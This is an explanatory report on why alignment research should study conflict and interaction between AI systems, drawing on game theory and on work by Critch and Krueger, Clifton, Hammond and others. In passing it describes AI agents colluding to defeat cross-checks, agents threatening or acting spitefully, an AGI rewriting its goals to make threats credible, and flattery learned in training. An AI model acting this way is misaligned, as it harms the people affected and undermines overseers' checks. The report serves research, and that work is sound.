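# The case for more alignment research on conflict and interaction between AI systems

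## One system and one overseer: what most alignment research assumes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. The problem exists because developers do not write out, rule by rule, how a modern system should behave. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns from vast amounts of text, and its developers then adjust it until its answers score well on some measure of quality. A model can score well for reasons nobody intended. For example, if the people who rate its answers reward flattery, it learns to flatter. The worry grows with AI agents, which take actions such as running code, spending money or sending messages with little supervision.

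Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined alignment narrowly in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Both may still misunderstand or make mistakes. In a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment. In this report, "overseer" means the person or organisation in H's position (game theorists say "principal").

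The definition covers only one A and one H. Single-system alignment is research on making one AI system do what its overseer wants, and it includes most of the field's standard methods.

### What the standard methods train and test

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has a model write two or more answers to the same request, and human raters mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a numerical score, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The result is one model with one score to maximise. There may be many raters, but the procedure combines their judgements into something like a single judge. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the most standard way of combining them corresponds to a Borda count, an election rule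 under which voters rank the options and each option earns points for its rank. The procedure doesn't cover what happens when the model's answer goes to another company's model, which replies in someone else's interest.

Testing before release also mostly examines a single model. Evaluators give a finished model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, and testers write prompts meant to get around its safeguards. Hammond and colleagues observe that these testers assume the attacker is a malicious human user. A model in use may instead meet other AI agents whose owners stand to gain if those agents manipulate or exploit it. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or a program reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, also usually covers one model at a time.

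All this makes sense if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, first appears as a single agent built by a single institution. In this scenario, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), the institution can measure the system's abilities, check its alignment, fix problems and add safeguards before release. They think that developers built most current methods with this scenario in mind, and that it leaves out a likely alternative, in which general ability first arises from many agents, each more limited, that pass work to one another.

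How widely the field shares this assumption is harder to measure. Hammond and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of AI safety research concerns a single AI system, often with a single human, but they support this with a list of prominent research agendas rather than a count of papers. Critch and Krueger (2020) made much the same observation five years earlier in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Both groups want more research on multiple systems, so they are not neutral, but they also give reasonable explanations for the focus on one. The case of one human and one system is conceptually simpler and still unsolved. Critch and Krueger regard solving it as the first prerequisite for everything else, because if people cannot get one system to serve one person, they are unlikely to succeed with many of each.

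### Four ways to delegate

Critch and Krueger prefer the term "delegation" because "alignment" becomes ambiguous when there are several parties. If ten AI systems serve ten people, "aligned" could mean that each system serves its own person, or that the ten systems together produce something the ten people would want, and one can be true without the other. The report therefore sorts cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, giving the number of humans first.

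- Single/single: one human, one AI system. A student asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of an essay.
- Single/multi: one human, several AI systems. The owner of a warehouse runs a fleet of robots. Every robot may drive perfectly well on its own, and the fleet may still jam an aisle. On a larger scale Critch and Krueger worry about machines that waste energy or pollute because they coordinate badly, and also about machines that coordinate better than anyone foresaw.
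- Multi/single: several humans, one AI system. A family shares one program that controls the heating, and its members disagree about the temperature. With a powerful system under a committee the disagreements get more serious. Should one worried member be able to order a shutdown, or must all of them agree?
- Multi/multi: several humans, several AI systems. A buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant haggle over a used car.

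A company or a government counts as one human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. AI systems count as separate if they run on separate computing units, each with fast connections inside it and only slow ones to the others, so copies of the same model can be many systems. Cases with several AI systems are multi-agent systems, which from here on means several AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether they serve one overseer or many.

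One of the four cases tends to lead to another. Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after somebody learns to delegate well to one powerful AI system, there will be pressure to involve more people and more systems. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators will also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories will want to build their own. A breakthrough in single/single delegation can therefore result in many systems at once, each serving a different party, before anyone has studied how they affect one another. Critch and Krueger conclude that progress on single/single problems can cause errors, including safety failures, in multi/multi settings if research on those settings does not keep pace.

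### How two faithful systems can both fail their overseers

Errors can occur even when every system does what its own overseer wants. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how good each possible outcome is by each player's own standards. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Such an outcome is stable, but not necessarily good.

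The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents the game with the payoffs below and notes that it is used to model arms races. Suppose two governments, A and B, each leave a decision about weapons to an AI system. Each system can hold back ("cooperate") or build up ("defect"). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

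| | B holds back | B builds up |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A builds up | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If both systems are perfectly intent-aligned and make no mistakes, each pursues exactly its own government's payoffs. If B holds back, A gets −1 by holding back and 0 by building up. If B builds up, A gets −3 by holding back and −2 by building up. Building up is better for A in both cases, so A's system builds up. B's system faces the same payoffs and does the same. Both governments get −2, although both would have had −1 if the two systems had held back.

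That outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. If both systems build up, one that switched alone would lower its government's payoff from −2 to −3. In every other outcome, a system that is holding back could raise its government's payoff by building up, from −1 to 0 if the other is also holding back and from −3 to −2 if the other is building up.

Both systems obeyed their governments and calculated correctly, and training them to be still more faithful would not change the payoffs in the table. Changing the game would help. Clifton calls what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator "greed" (here 0 instead of −1) and what it saves by defecting against a defector "fear" (here −2 instead of −3). Both equal 1. If a treaty imposed a penalty of 2 for building up, building up would yield −2 against a rival that holds back and −4 against one that builds up. Holding back would then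 be better in both cases, and two equally faithful systems would end at −1 each. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, provided that somebody can enforce it.

This example shows that AI systems can each serve their own overseer faithfully and still produce a result that the overseers together would not choose. It does not show how often real AI systems will face such a game. In the Stag Hunt, which Clifton discusses alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in this game, as is mutual defection, and the players only have to trust each other to choose cooperation. Real disputes also involve secrets, long negotiations and some ability to watch the other side, which a four-cell table leaves out. Clifton also warns that AI systems may not behave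 like the rational players that game theory assumes.

### The case in five premises

The argument for more alignment research on conflict and interaction between AI systems therefore needs more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The version below combines points from Critch and Krueger, Clifton, and Hammond and colleagues.

1. Powerful AI systems will be many, and they will interact.
2. Their interaction can go badly wrong.
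3. Aligning each system with its own overseer, or waiting for more capable systems, will not reliably prevent this.
4. Researchers can do useful work on the problem now.
5. Too little of that work is being done.

The argument needs all five premises, and people dispute each of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at only about 33%. A one-in-three chance of a very large problem can still justify a good deal of research, but agreeing with the first two or three premises does little to settle what the next researcher should work on.

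The claim that there will be many powerful systems fails if one company or government pulls so far ahead that its AI has no serious rival. Clifton notes that one might expect sudden jumps in ability to make this more likely, and that a single dominant actor would seem to mean less conflict, at least after it became dominant.

Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how badly interaction between AI systems could go. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which governments concluded 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped to send the American stock market into a sudden plunge. The time people have to react seems to matter a lot, since diplomats had years to agree the treaty while traders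 had only minutes to respond to the crash. Critch and Krueger make the value judgement that it is wise to prepare technical solutions before the world needs them, without saying which view is right.

People who accept the game theory still disagree about the third premise. A sceptic can reply that a capable system that really served its overseer would foresee a mutual loss and negotiate to avoid it. Hammond and colleagues partly agree. They expect miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims fail to choose actions that fit together, to become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating. They do not expect the same improvement where agents' aims differ, or where agents cooperate in ways that people do not want, and think that greater ability may make those outcomes worse.

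Hammond and colleagues list directions that researchers can pursue now, including tests of how models behave toward other agents and secure protocols for interactions between them. They also admit that researchers are still working out specifically how harm would occur, which makes it hard to know what to test for. The work could also backfire. Critch and Krueger warn that methods that help AI systems coordinate with one another, without including people, could end up shutting people out of economic life.

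Hammond and colleagues call the risks of multi-agent systems "systematically underappreciated and understudied", but they concede that the simpler problem of making one system safe is far from solved, which a reader could take as a reason to solve that problem first. Multi-agent risks are also getting more attention. *Distributional AGI Safety* appeared in December 2025. A month later, *Institutional AI* (2026) proposed that alignment research should focus on the whole system of agents, including its roles, incentives and lines of accountability. In April, *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) sorted multi-agent risks by scale, from the local rules by which agents interact to cascades through whole populations.

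## Who has argued for this work, and for what reasons

People have accepted these premises for quite different reasons. Some want to prevent suffering, others want humanity to survive, and others mainly want AI systems that work well together. A project that looks urgent to people with one of these goals can look useless, or even harmful, to people with another.

### Harm on purpose

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Clifton's agenda, works to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. In a 2021 account of its multi-agent work, CLR ranked "agential" s-risks, in which agents deliberately cause great suffering, among the largest s-risks when severity is weighted by likelihood.

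An AI system could cause suffering on purpose because of how it bargains. Suppose system A threatens to do something terrible unless system B hands over resources. If A always carries out its threats and B never gives in, the terrible thing happens and neither system gets what it wanted. Clifton points out that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so both systems could have done better. This outcome is possible even if both serve their overseers faithfully.

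A system could also come to want harm for its own sake. CLR looks for clues in evolutionary explanations of human spite. Punishing people who don't do what one wants can be useful, for example, and those who punish may come to value punishment in itself. Hurting a rival even when it also hurts oneself can show how far one will go in a dispute. CLR suspects that some ways of training AI agents, perhaps especially those that pit many agents against one another, could create similar pressures. This would be an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, so part of CLR's case is for alignment research that tries to keep a system from wanting the worst outcomes even if it goes wrong in other ways.

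Clifton expects AI to change conflict. AI systems may differ from people in how well they can make credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others have good reason to believe. They may also be able to rewrite themselves or build successors, and to model one another in new ways. Some of these changes could be beneficial. Court-enforced contracts, for example, are credible commitments, and they seem to have made a lot of trade possible. But the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more powerful.

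CLR therefore wants research on ways of bargaining that limit the damage when talks fail, such as giving an agent a harmless extra goal for others to threaten, and on common standards among AI developers for how their agents bargain. It also wants tools that show how a model reasons about other agents, and training that searches for situations in which a model fails to cooperate. Clifton's agenda adds questions about people who use narrow but powerful AI tools, because these people could get into the same conflicts even if no AI system had goals of its own.

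CLR concedes that this work is more clearly important to people who give special weight to preventing suffering. It argues that others should care too, since conflict could kill everyone, make other disasters more likely, or waste resources that a flourishing civilisation would need. But CLR simply assumes that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is likely enough to worry about, and acknowledges that "some very smart people disagree". Anyone who thinks capable systems will nearly always reach a deal has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

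### Survival among many machines

Critch and Krueger focus on human extinction because it is fairly concrete and almost everybody agrees that it would be bad, so computer scientists can discuss it without first settling what a good future looks like.

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change. Such a technology needn't be smarter than people in every way. A virus can kill a much more complex organism just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that copied themselves fast enough might overwhelm human civilisation the same way. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent technology would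 probably make the Earth unliveable unless somebody worked hard to prevent it. They don't claim to know how much effort that would take, and developers don't choose their systems at random, so the argument leaves the size of the risk open.

No single system has to cause the catastrophe. In one of their examples, Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning development but lacks a key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and A's system finds it and becomes prepotent. Nobody made a coordinated effort to align the resulting combination.

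Critch and Krueger describe 29 research directions, which they decline to rank, and discuss the possible side effects of each. Twelve of the directions concern one person and one AI system, and only four concern several people and several AI systems.

A few months later, Critch (2020) scored ten existing fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally grave as human extinction. The table gives his scores out of 10 for how much each field helps with existential safety and how neglected it was in 2020. The second column shows the simplest setting to which each field applies; "zero" means the setting need not include a human.

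| Research area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable to people) | Single/single | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability in machine learning | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Multi/single | 6 | 3 |
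| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (basic theory of agents and decisions) | Zero/single | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 |
| Robustness to conditions unlike those in training | Zero/single | 1 | 3 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 1 |

Critch favors some kinds of multi-agent research over others. He gives a low score to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, because he thinks companies will mostly use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines that could endanger society. He still gives it 6 out of 10 for educational value, because researchers in the field see firsthand how hard it is to get groups of agents to behave well. He also expected its neglect score to fall to 0 by 2030.

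Preference learning, the field behind the reward models in RLHF, scores even lower. Critch argues that it mainly helps companies release products sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He extends this argument to alignment research in general, and Christiano disputes it in the comments under the post. Yet interpretability, which also concerns a single system, gets one of the two highest scores. A major reason is that institutions that can't understand one another's AI systems may find it hard to cooperate or to govern those systems.

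The three fields that involve several humans average 7, while the other seven average about 3.6. The scores therefore support research on how groups of people can jointly oversee AI more than research on how multiple AI systems interact. Critch thinks computer scientists can help most by preparing for rules that the public will later demand. A company can easily dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if a method for meeting it is ten years of research away, but much less easily if someone has already published one.

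Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective". They also apply to each field as researchers practised it in 2020, so useful work may still be possible in a field with a low score.

He has another reason to worry about large numbers of AI systems. Suppose people perform some AI-related operation a million times and want to be 55% sure that none leads to extinction. Each operation must then have about a 99.99994% probability of being safe, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is roughly 0.55. This supports making each system extremely reliable as well as studying many systems together. The calculation also gets harder when systems affect one another, because what one does can change the risk from the next.

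### The benefits of cooperation

Other researchers emphasise the potential benefits to people. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe that people need to cooperate on everything from sharing a road to keeping the peace, and they want AI to make this easier. They ask for research on the abilities that cooperation requires, such as understanding other agents, communicating with them and making commitments that others can trust, and on the institutions that support it. Researchers in the field of Cooperative AI, which takes its name from this programme, try to help AI systems and their users find and keep mutually beneficial arrangements. These reasons don't depend on any view about extinction or the far future, and CLR cites the agenda as an example of work with motives other than s-risks.

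*Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that AI agents with conflicting incentives or incompatible designs may produce poor results for society when they act jointly, and that current thinking about agent design overlooks this. It calls for a systematic research agenda that includes alignment among several agents.

### Risks and abilities that belong to the group

Hammond and colleagues appeal to the widest range of values. They worry about unfair bias, loss of privacy and unclear responsibility for harm, as well as war and dangerous new abilities, so a financial regulator and someone worried about extinction could both find a reason to act. They argue that alignment is not enough, because AI agents that serve people with opposed interests can still end up in conflict, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that errors that would be tolerable in one agent can compound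 across a network, and that a group of agents may have dangerous abilities or goals that none of its members has.

They consider the problem urgent because groups of AI agents, though still rare when they wrote, already traded assets worth millions of dollars and recommended actions to military commanders. The most expensive systems are also likely to be very numerous, because software is cheap to copy and a company can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies.

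Some of this should concern even people who care only about aligning single systems. Hammond and colleagues note that more and more AI safety proposals implicitly rely on several systems, as when one model checks another's work. Such a safeguard could fail if AI agents collude, meaning that they cooperate in a way that harms people or defeats a check that relies on their independence. Hammond and colleagues want research to start with testing models in groups. They also call for secure ways for agents to interact, and for lessons from fields that already supervise many interacting parties, such as financial regulation.

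Tomašev and colleagues worry more about agents that work together very well than about agents that fight. They describe a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence arises from many agents with different skills. In their example, one agent is assigned a financial report and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first puts the results together. The group can produce the report even if no member could do it alone. With enough agents and enough kinds of task, the same division of labour might cover everything that people routinely do.

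They expect this mainly because of cost. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists and for software that sends each task to the right one. They also argue that individual models have very uneven skills, and that most at the time struggled with software tasks that would take a person three hours or more. Newer models may not share that limit. The cost argument doesn't depend on single models staying weak, but a cheap enough general model would weaken it.

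The danger in this scenario is that a patchwork may go unnoticed, because it has no obvious release date and no single owner who could test it beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents can routinely solve but individual agents cannot, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They want to place agents in controlled markets, separated from the open internet and real financial systems, where a person approves actions before they affect the outside world. Safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation would add more layers of defence. This layered approach works only if the layers tend not to fail for the same reasons.

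Bariach and Law (2026) make a similar case to a general audience in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They argue that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough, and that safety will depend on the world that AI agents share as they begin to collaborate.

The people making these arguments overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. Clifton is one of the 43 people who wrote the report with Hammond, and two of Tomašev's four co-authors, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, also contributed to it.

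| Advocates | Main concern | Who might share it | Research they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR and Clifton | Deliberate suffering through threats or spite | Above all, people who put preventing suffering first | Safer bargaining; preventing a desire to harm |
| Critch and Krueger | Extinction after people lose control | Nearly everyone who wants humanity to survive | Oversight by many people of many systems |
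| Dafoe and colleagues | Missed gains from cooperation | Anyone who benefits from cooperation | Communication, commitment and institutions |
| Hammond and colleagues | Conflict, collusion and failures to coordinate | Regulators, users and safety researchers | Group tests, secure interaction, lessons from other fields |
| Tomašev and colleagues | General intelligence that nobody recognises or controls | Anyone who wants AGI to be safe and accountable | Controlled markets and monitoring of groups |

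### When the demands conflict

A project that trains agents from different companies to cooperate, even where their interests partly differ, would appeal to both CLR and Dafoe and colleagues because it could prevent destructive fights. Critch also sees more promise in such work than in the rest of multi-agent reinforcement learning, but he repeats the warning from his work with Krueger that machines that cooperate well with each other could shut people out. Tomašev and colleagues are cautious for a different reason, because they expect that if agents become very easy to connect, the network could grow complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. They would presumably want the controlled markets and the monitoring in place first.

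## Why capable agents can fail to reach a deal

Much of the case for this research depends on capable agents fighting when they could have made a deal, which seems like a mistake they would avoid. Political scientists face the same puzzle with war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides would do better to agree on the war's outcome beforehand and save the lives and money. Some wars may happen because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the gains while other people die. Fearon didn't deny that these explanations matter, but he set them aside to ask whether rational leaders who took all the losses into account could still go to war, and his answers don't require the parties to be human.

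### A deal that should always exist

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. They could be two governments, or two AI systems acting for rival companies. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize and B has a 40% chance. Fighting costs each side 20, win or lose. On average A gets 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from fighting, and B gets 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. (The example is a variant of Fearon's own, in which two people with equal chances can fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each.)

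Both sides do better than fighting if A gets more than 40 and B gets more than 20, so A's share can be anything between 40 and 80. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width equals the 40 that fighting would destroy. An obvious choice is to divide the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning, with 60 for A and 40 for B. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes another method, in which A and B run a simulation of the war that both trust and give the prize to the simulated winner. A would win 60% of the time, so the averages would again be 60 and 40, without the losses of a real fight.

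A good explanation of the fight has to show why the two sides can't find a division in the bargaining range, or can't rely on one once they have found it. A's expected gain from fighting isn't enough to explain it, because 40 is better than nothing but less than A would get from a deal. The lack of a world government to stop the fight isn't enough either.

### Secrets and reasons to lie

Now suppose each side believes that it would win with probability 0.75. Each expects 75 − 20 = 55 from fighting and refuses to accept less. Together they demand 110, but there is only 100 to share. Because fighting would cost each side 20, a deal is still possible if they are somewhat overconfident, but not if their two probabilities add up to more than 1.4.

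If both sides are confident of winning a fight, they can't both be right, and rational parties would know it. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of their chances, so each side must know something the other doesn't. Even then, each should treat the other's confidence as a sign that its own estimate may be too high. They could share what they know, agree on an estimate and divide the prize without fighting. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't explain the fight, and something must also stop them from sharing what they know.

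Capable agents can fail to reach a deal because each can gain by lying about its strength. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and each loses 20 by fighting. A has a 60% chance of winning if B is as weak as it looks, but only 30% if B has a secret weapon. A strong B therefore expects 70 − 20 = 50 from fighting, while a weak B expects 40 − 20 = 20. A can make one final offer. If it offers 50, B accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and A keeps 50. If A offers just over 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps almost 80, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 30 − 20 = 10 on average. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth about 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59. That is more than the 50 A could keep safely, so A does best to make the low offer, knowing it carries a 30% risk of a fight.

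A learns nothing if B claims to have the weapon, because a weak B would claim the same in the hope of raising A's offer from 20 to 50. B can be more convincing if it does something a weak party wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising troops. Fearon points out that such signals often work because they create a real danger of war.

His examples include the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it announced this, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Japan offered compromises several times before the war, but Russia made no real concessions.

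In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that AI will make such misjudgements more likely. He is writing about a war between AI systems and people, but some of his reasons also apply to a conflict between two AI systems: a system's test score gives little idea of whether it would win, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and it is hard to work out a system's plans by looking inside it. Other reasons don't apply, such as his point that weapons designed to kill people may not work on machines.

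On the other hand, AI systems may be able to prove things to one another that governments can't. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written after his agenda, Clifton imagines two systems that each make a copy of themselves. The copies inspect one another and report back only what the originals need for a settlement, so B could prove that it has a weapon without revealing how the weapon works. When proof is easy and safe, a strong system has good reason to provide it, so one that stays silent looks weak. Systems may then reveal private information even if nobody demands it.

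### Promises that will not hold

Suppose next that A and B have no secrets from each other, but the balance of power is about to change. They are competing for an oil field that pays 10 a year for ten years. A's chance of winning a war is 60% this year but will drop to 10% from next year, because B is growing. A war this year is still worth 40 to A and 20 to B, and a promise to split each year's income 60/40 would still be better for both.

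Next year there will be 90 left to fight over, and B will expect 0.9 × 90 − 20 = 61 from a war. Whatever B promised earlier, it won't then accept less than 61, which leaves A with at most 29. Even if B gives A all of the first year's income, A can count on no more than 39 in total. Fighting now is worth 40 to A, so A attacks. A knows everything about B and would have preferred the 60/40 deal, but B can't commit to keeping it.

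Under the general rule in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), parties that can't bind themselves will fight when the coming shift in power is larger than what peace would save. In the example, the value of war to B rises from 20 to 61, a shift of 41, while peace saves 40. If A's chance of winning fell only to 30%, the value of war to B would rise to 43, a shift of 23, and B could credibly offer A up to 57 in total. Peace would then be possible, but only if B didn't use its new strength to take everything it could.

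Fearon stresses that the declining side, A, fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B is strong, even if it doesn't expect B to attack later. The speed of the shift in power matters a great deal, and Goldstein expects AI abilities to grow in sudden jumps, partly because AI systems may help to improve themselves. Goldstein also describes disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. If people and an AI system negotiate over whether it may improve itself or must have an off-switch, any concession changes who would win the next dispute. Powell's examples of such sources of power include the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel and Syria fought over in 1967.

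An advantage for whoever strikes first has a similar effect. Suppose a surprise attack raises either side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. A would then expect 65 from attacking first and B would expect 45. These total more than 100, so no division of the 100 makes both willing to wait. Both would prefer a deal in which neither attacks, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause a war by themselves. He thinks they more often narrow the bargaining range, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

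Peace can also be expensive to keep. If A had to spend 25 on weapons to protect a share of 60, it would end up with 35 and might prefer to fight. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war.

Powell thinks commitment problems explain some wars that secrets can't. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By 1939 it was much surer, and what it had learned made it more willing to fight. In long civil wars, both sides usually know each other's strength after a few years but keep fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two main causes of war to competition over AI and also finds commitment problems the greater worry.

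### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes can't be divided. Only one prince can hold a throne, for example. If A and B can't divide their prize, one of them gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Whoever gets nothing would rather fight, since war is worth 40 to A and 20 to B.

Fearon himself found this explanation the least convincing. Whoever gets the prize can usually pay the other side or give way on some other issue. The two sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that war is already a sort of lottery for the prize, with heavy losses for both sides, and that A and B could hold the same lottery without those losses. If A has a 60% chance of winning the draw, their average results are 60 and 40, the same as if they had divided the prize that way.

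If B loses the draw, it has nothing, while fighting would still bring it 20 on average, so it has a reason to fight. The lottery helps only if the loser has to honour the result, as in binding arbitration. Powell therefore counts indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three explanations to two. The trusted simulation has to be binding for the same reason, since it can show A and B who would probably win but can't make the loser hand over the prize.

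### Chicken and the race to commit

Honest agents who can keep their promises still have to choose a deal. Every division that gives A between 40 and 80 is at least as good as fighting for both, but A would like 80 and B would like A to have only 40. If both hold out for what they want, they fight. The simplest model of this problem is Chicken, a game in which two drivers race toward each other and each can swerve or hold firm. Clifton's agenda uses these payoffs, with A's first:

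| | B swerves | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A holds firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best to hold firm if the other swerves and to swerve if the other holds firm. The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and a mixed equilibrium in which both choose at random. A driver will choose at random only if both choices are equally good on average. If the other driver holds firm with probability *q*, swerving yields −*q* on average, and holding firm yields (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.1, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver holds firm 10% of the time and they crash in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of plays.

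If the crash costs 100 instead of 10, the same calculation gives a *q* of 0.01, and the drivers crash once in 10,000 plays. The average damage per play also falls, from 0.1 to 0.01, because crashes become 100 times rarer but only 10 times worse. In this model, more destructive weapons therefore don't lead to more destruction, provided each side correctly predicts how the other will behave. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry that the losses from failed bargaining will grow as AI systems become more powerful. But the payoffs include only the drivers' own losses, so harm to bystanders doesn't make them more careful.

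The greater danger is that a driver may act before the game begins. Suppose A throws its steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. A can no longer swerve, so B swerves, taking −1 rather than −10, and A gets 1. B could have done the same to A, so each wants to be first. Clifton calls this a commitment race, a term he credits to Daniel Kokotajlo. If both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they will certainly crash.

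Even intelligent drivers can crash this way. Suppose that both drivers swerve if neither commits, and that a driver thinks there is a probability *r* that the other has already committed. Committing is then worth 1 − 11*r* on average, and waiting is worth −*r*, so committing is better whenever *r* is below 0.1. Two drivers who each put this risk at 5% will both commit and crash, because each chose sensibly given a wrong belief about the other. If a crash is worth −100, a driver should commit only when the risk is below 1%, so higher stakes call for caution here too, but two drivers who both wrongly put the risk below 1% will still crash.

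The same thing can happen in the dispute over 100. A might bind itself to take at least 70, and B might bind itself to take at least 50. Either demand would succeed on its own, since B would rather have 30 than a war worth 20, and A would rather have 50 than a war worth 40. But together the demands come to 120, so the two sides fight.

An AI system might also bind itself by rewriting its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI might have reason to do this so that it can bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. If A gave itself a desire to punish anyone who refused its demand for 70, B would have good reason to believe the threat. This works only if B can see at least part of A's goals. Clifton's agenda therefore leaves open whether greater openness would help. A government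 that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, but openness also gives a driver more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see it happen.

### Different ideas of what is fair

Two agents can both be willing to cooperate and still insist on incompatible deals, because they disagree about what is fair. Stastny and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. The Prisoner's Dilemma hides it, since that game has one obvious cooperative outcome. The dispute over 100 has many, and at least three principles for choosing among them sound reasonable:

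- Equal shares give A 50 and B 50.
- Division by the odds of winning gives A 60 and B 40.
- Division in proportion to what each would get from fighting, which is 40 and 20, gives A about 67 and B about 33.

Both sides prefer any of these three results to war. But if A insists on about 67 and B insists on equal shares, they demand about 117 between them. They could know each other's strength, costs and principles perfectly and still disagree, because no fact about the war determines which principle is right. Training an agent to cooperate may therefore achieve little if the agent later meets one that has learned a different idea of cooperation.

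### Agents that mind conflict less

Clifton's essay also considers spiteful agents, which, unlike those in the examples so far, see a benefit in the other side's losses. Suppose A and B each count every unit the other gets as half a unit lost to themselves. War now looks better to both because it hurts the other side. A will settle for no less than about 53 instead of 40, and B for no less than about 33 instead of 20, so the bargaining range shrinks from 40 units to about 13. If each counts the other's gains as a full loss to itself, both will accept only a 60/40 split, and if they are any more spiteful, no split is acceptable to both.

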